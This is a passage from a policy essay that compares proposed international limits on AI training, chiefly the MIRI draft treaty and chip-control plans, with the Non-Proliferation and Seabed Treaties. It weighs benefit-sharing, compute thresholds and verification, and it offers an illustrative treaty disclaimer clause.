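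In the review of nuclear analogies, Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The offer of civilian technology helped them persuade other countries, but it could not have replaced agreement between the two of them.

### What the AI drafts offer

The MIRI draft, among the most detailed proposals for limiting AI, is almost entirely about limits. None of its fifteen articles creates a duty to share AI's benefits, and its preamble only expresses a wish to preserve access to them. Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affirms that all parties should have the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also includes Article IV, which has no equivalent in the MIRI draft.

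Power would also be very concentrated. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council, which would decide unanimously. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run above 10²² operations. An Indian hospital group could therefore need American and Chinese permission to train a fairly large diagnostic model.

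The main incentive to join is that only members could own the chips the agreement covers, which is an odd benefit because the agreement itself would take those chips away from everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a similar plan, a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict the most advanced chips to participating states. It is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to countries that do not accept safeguards. Developing countries liked that part of the nuclear bargain least.

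Other proposals come closer to Article IV. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a joint research laboratory and the distribution of AI resources among the possible incentives for signing, though certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that member states develop advanced AI jointly and share the benefits fairly among themselves. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards joining safety limits with benefit-sharing. It combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, transfers of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

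Countries might ask for less compensation if a cap on training had a time limit, because they would be postponing an opportunity instead of giving it up. Finke recommends capping training for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. However, countries would have to believe the leaders, and those that have waited more than fifty years for nuclear disarmament may be hard to persuade.

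Finke also expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless someone builds chips that other governments can switch off. He thinks a good reputation would be worth more if countries with and without advanced AI kept gaining from trade with each other. Sharing benefits could therefore help enforcement a little, even if it were not a condition of the limit.

### How far does the seabed comparison hold?

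The United States had no plans to put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor when it negotiated the Seabed Treaty. AI companies, by contrast, already sell products that a strict limit would affect. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation as the MIRI draft would allow for a new model. By 2025, about thirty models had exceeded the limit at least tenfold. In this respect, the draft resembles the proposed halt to producing nuclear material for weapons more than it resembles the Seabed Treaty. The Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty failed to achieve that halt.

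Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, does not yet exist, so a ban on that alone might be more like the seabed ban. But nobody knows how much training would produce it. Scher and colleagues therefore set their cap well below the largest existing models, which puts it in conflict with a profitable industry.

A limit on AI is also harder to draw. Twelve miles from shore is the same distance whoever measures it, and it does not change with technology. Inspectors can count the operations in a training run, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, well below the cap. They would therefore restrict research as well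 and let a technical body change the thresholds. Governments would be agreeing to a limit that could later become stricter.

The seabed limit applied mostly to navies, which governments control directly. Private companies, however, build most advanced AI and employ many of the people who understand it. Singer wants American officials to work closely with these companies in talks with China, while being aware of their interests. Those interests would make it difficult to keep safety limits separate from benefit-sharing in domestic politics. Oil companies cared strongly about the continental shelf but had no obvious stake in seabed missiles. An AI company would have reason to lobby over safety limits, export controls and any sharing of computing power, because all of them affect the same products.

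The seabed and AI cases differ most in their equipment. Mining nodules didn't require missile launchers, so the seabed negotiators could ban launchers without affecting mining. But the same AI chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Some models also have both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair them or a criminal exploit them.

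Whether sharing AI's benefits weakens a safety limit depends on what countries share. Chips can help the recipient build dangerous systems of its own. Access through a developer's servers is easier to supervise. Money carries the least direct risk, so governments could negotiate revenue-sharing separately without weakening a safety limit. Revenue-sharing would be the easiest benefit to separate, but developing countries seem least interested in it.

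The link between a training cap and access to computing power is substantive, in Haas's sense, because limiting how many chips a country may run without supervision also partly determines what that country can do with AI.

### An illustrative disclaimer clause

The dispute over maritime boundaries was a substantive link between seabed arms control and the law of the sea, and the negotiators dealt with it through the disclaimer in Article IV. A similar clause for AI might read as follows. This wording is an illustration that no government has proposed.

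> Nothing in this Agreement shall be interpreted as supporting or prejudicing the position of any Party on:
>
> (a) national controls on the export of AI chips, chip-making equipment or AI models;
>
> (b) its rights and duties under trade agreements;
>
> (c) intellectual property, or the ownership of data used to train AI systems;
>
> (d) any claim to receive, or duty to provide, computing power, AI systems or revenue from them.

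The clause would be most useful between the United States and China. China could sign a safety agreement without accepting American export controls as legitimate, and the United States could sign without promising to relax them. Developing countries could sign and still claim a share of computing power, and nobody could cite their signatures as evidence that they had dropped the claim.

Its first weakness is in paragraph (a), because a treaty cannot be neutral about export controls and also impose them. The MIRI draft would require members to track sales of advanced chips and keep the chips from countries outside the agreement. The drafters would have to add "except as this Agreement provides", and that exception would cover much of what countries were arguing about. The seabed negotiators did not have this problem, because a government could keep its missiles off the ocean floor without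 enforcing anyone's maritime claim.

Trade raises a similar difficulty. If members banned AI services from a country outside the agreement, that country might complain that they had broken an earlier trade treaty. The disclaimer would preserve both sides' arguments, but it would not settle which obligation took priority before a trade tribunal. Governments would need a separate rule on conflicts between treaties, and adopting one would be a decision about trade.

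Paragraph (c) could establish that a company does not give up its trade secrets by showing them to inspectors. But the MIRI draft would require companies to report the code and data for their larger permitted training runs, and an inspector who learned a valuable method would still know it, regardless of who owned it under the clause.

Computing power is probably the hardest case. Suppose a university in Kenya buys three servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and puts them in one building. The MIRI draft would require international monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, so the university would need to move its servers to a supervised facility. If Kenya had stayed outside the agreement, members would try to stop it from getting the chips at all. Paragraph (d) would preserve Kenya's claim to computing power in principle, but the rest of the agreement would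 determine how much it could have.

The disclaimer would work much better with a limit on a particular use of AI. MIRI's researchers suggest that, as a first step towards their proposed agreement, the United States and China promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Neither country would have to give up chips, open its laboratories or change its trade rules to keep that promise, so there would be little to disclaim.

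The promise would be hard to verify, however. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recalls that in 2015 the United States and China agreed not to hack for commercial secrets to gain a competitive advantage. The agreement did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. Inspectors can at least count chips, but a limit that relies on counting them is the hardest kind to separate from the question of who gets to have them.
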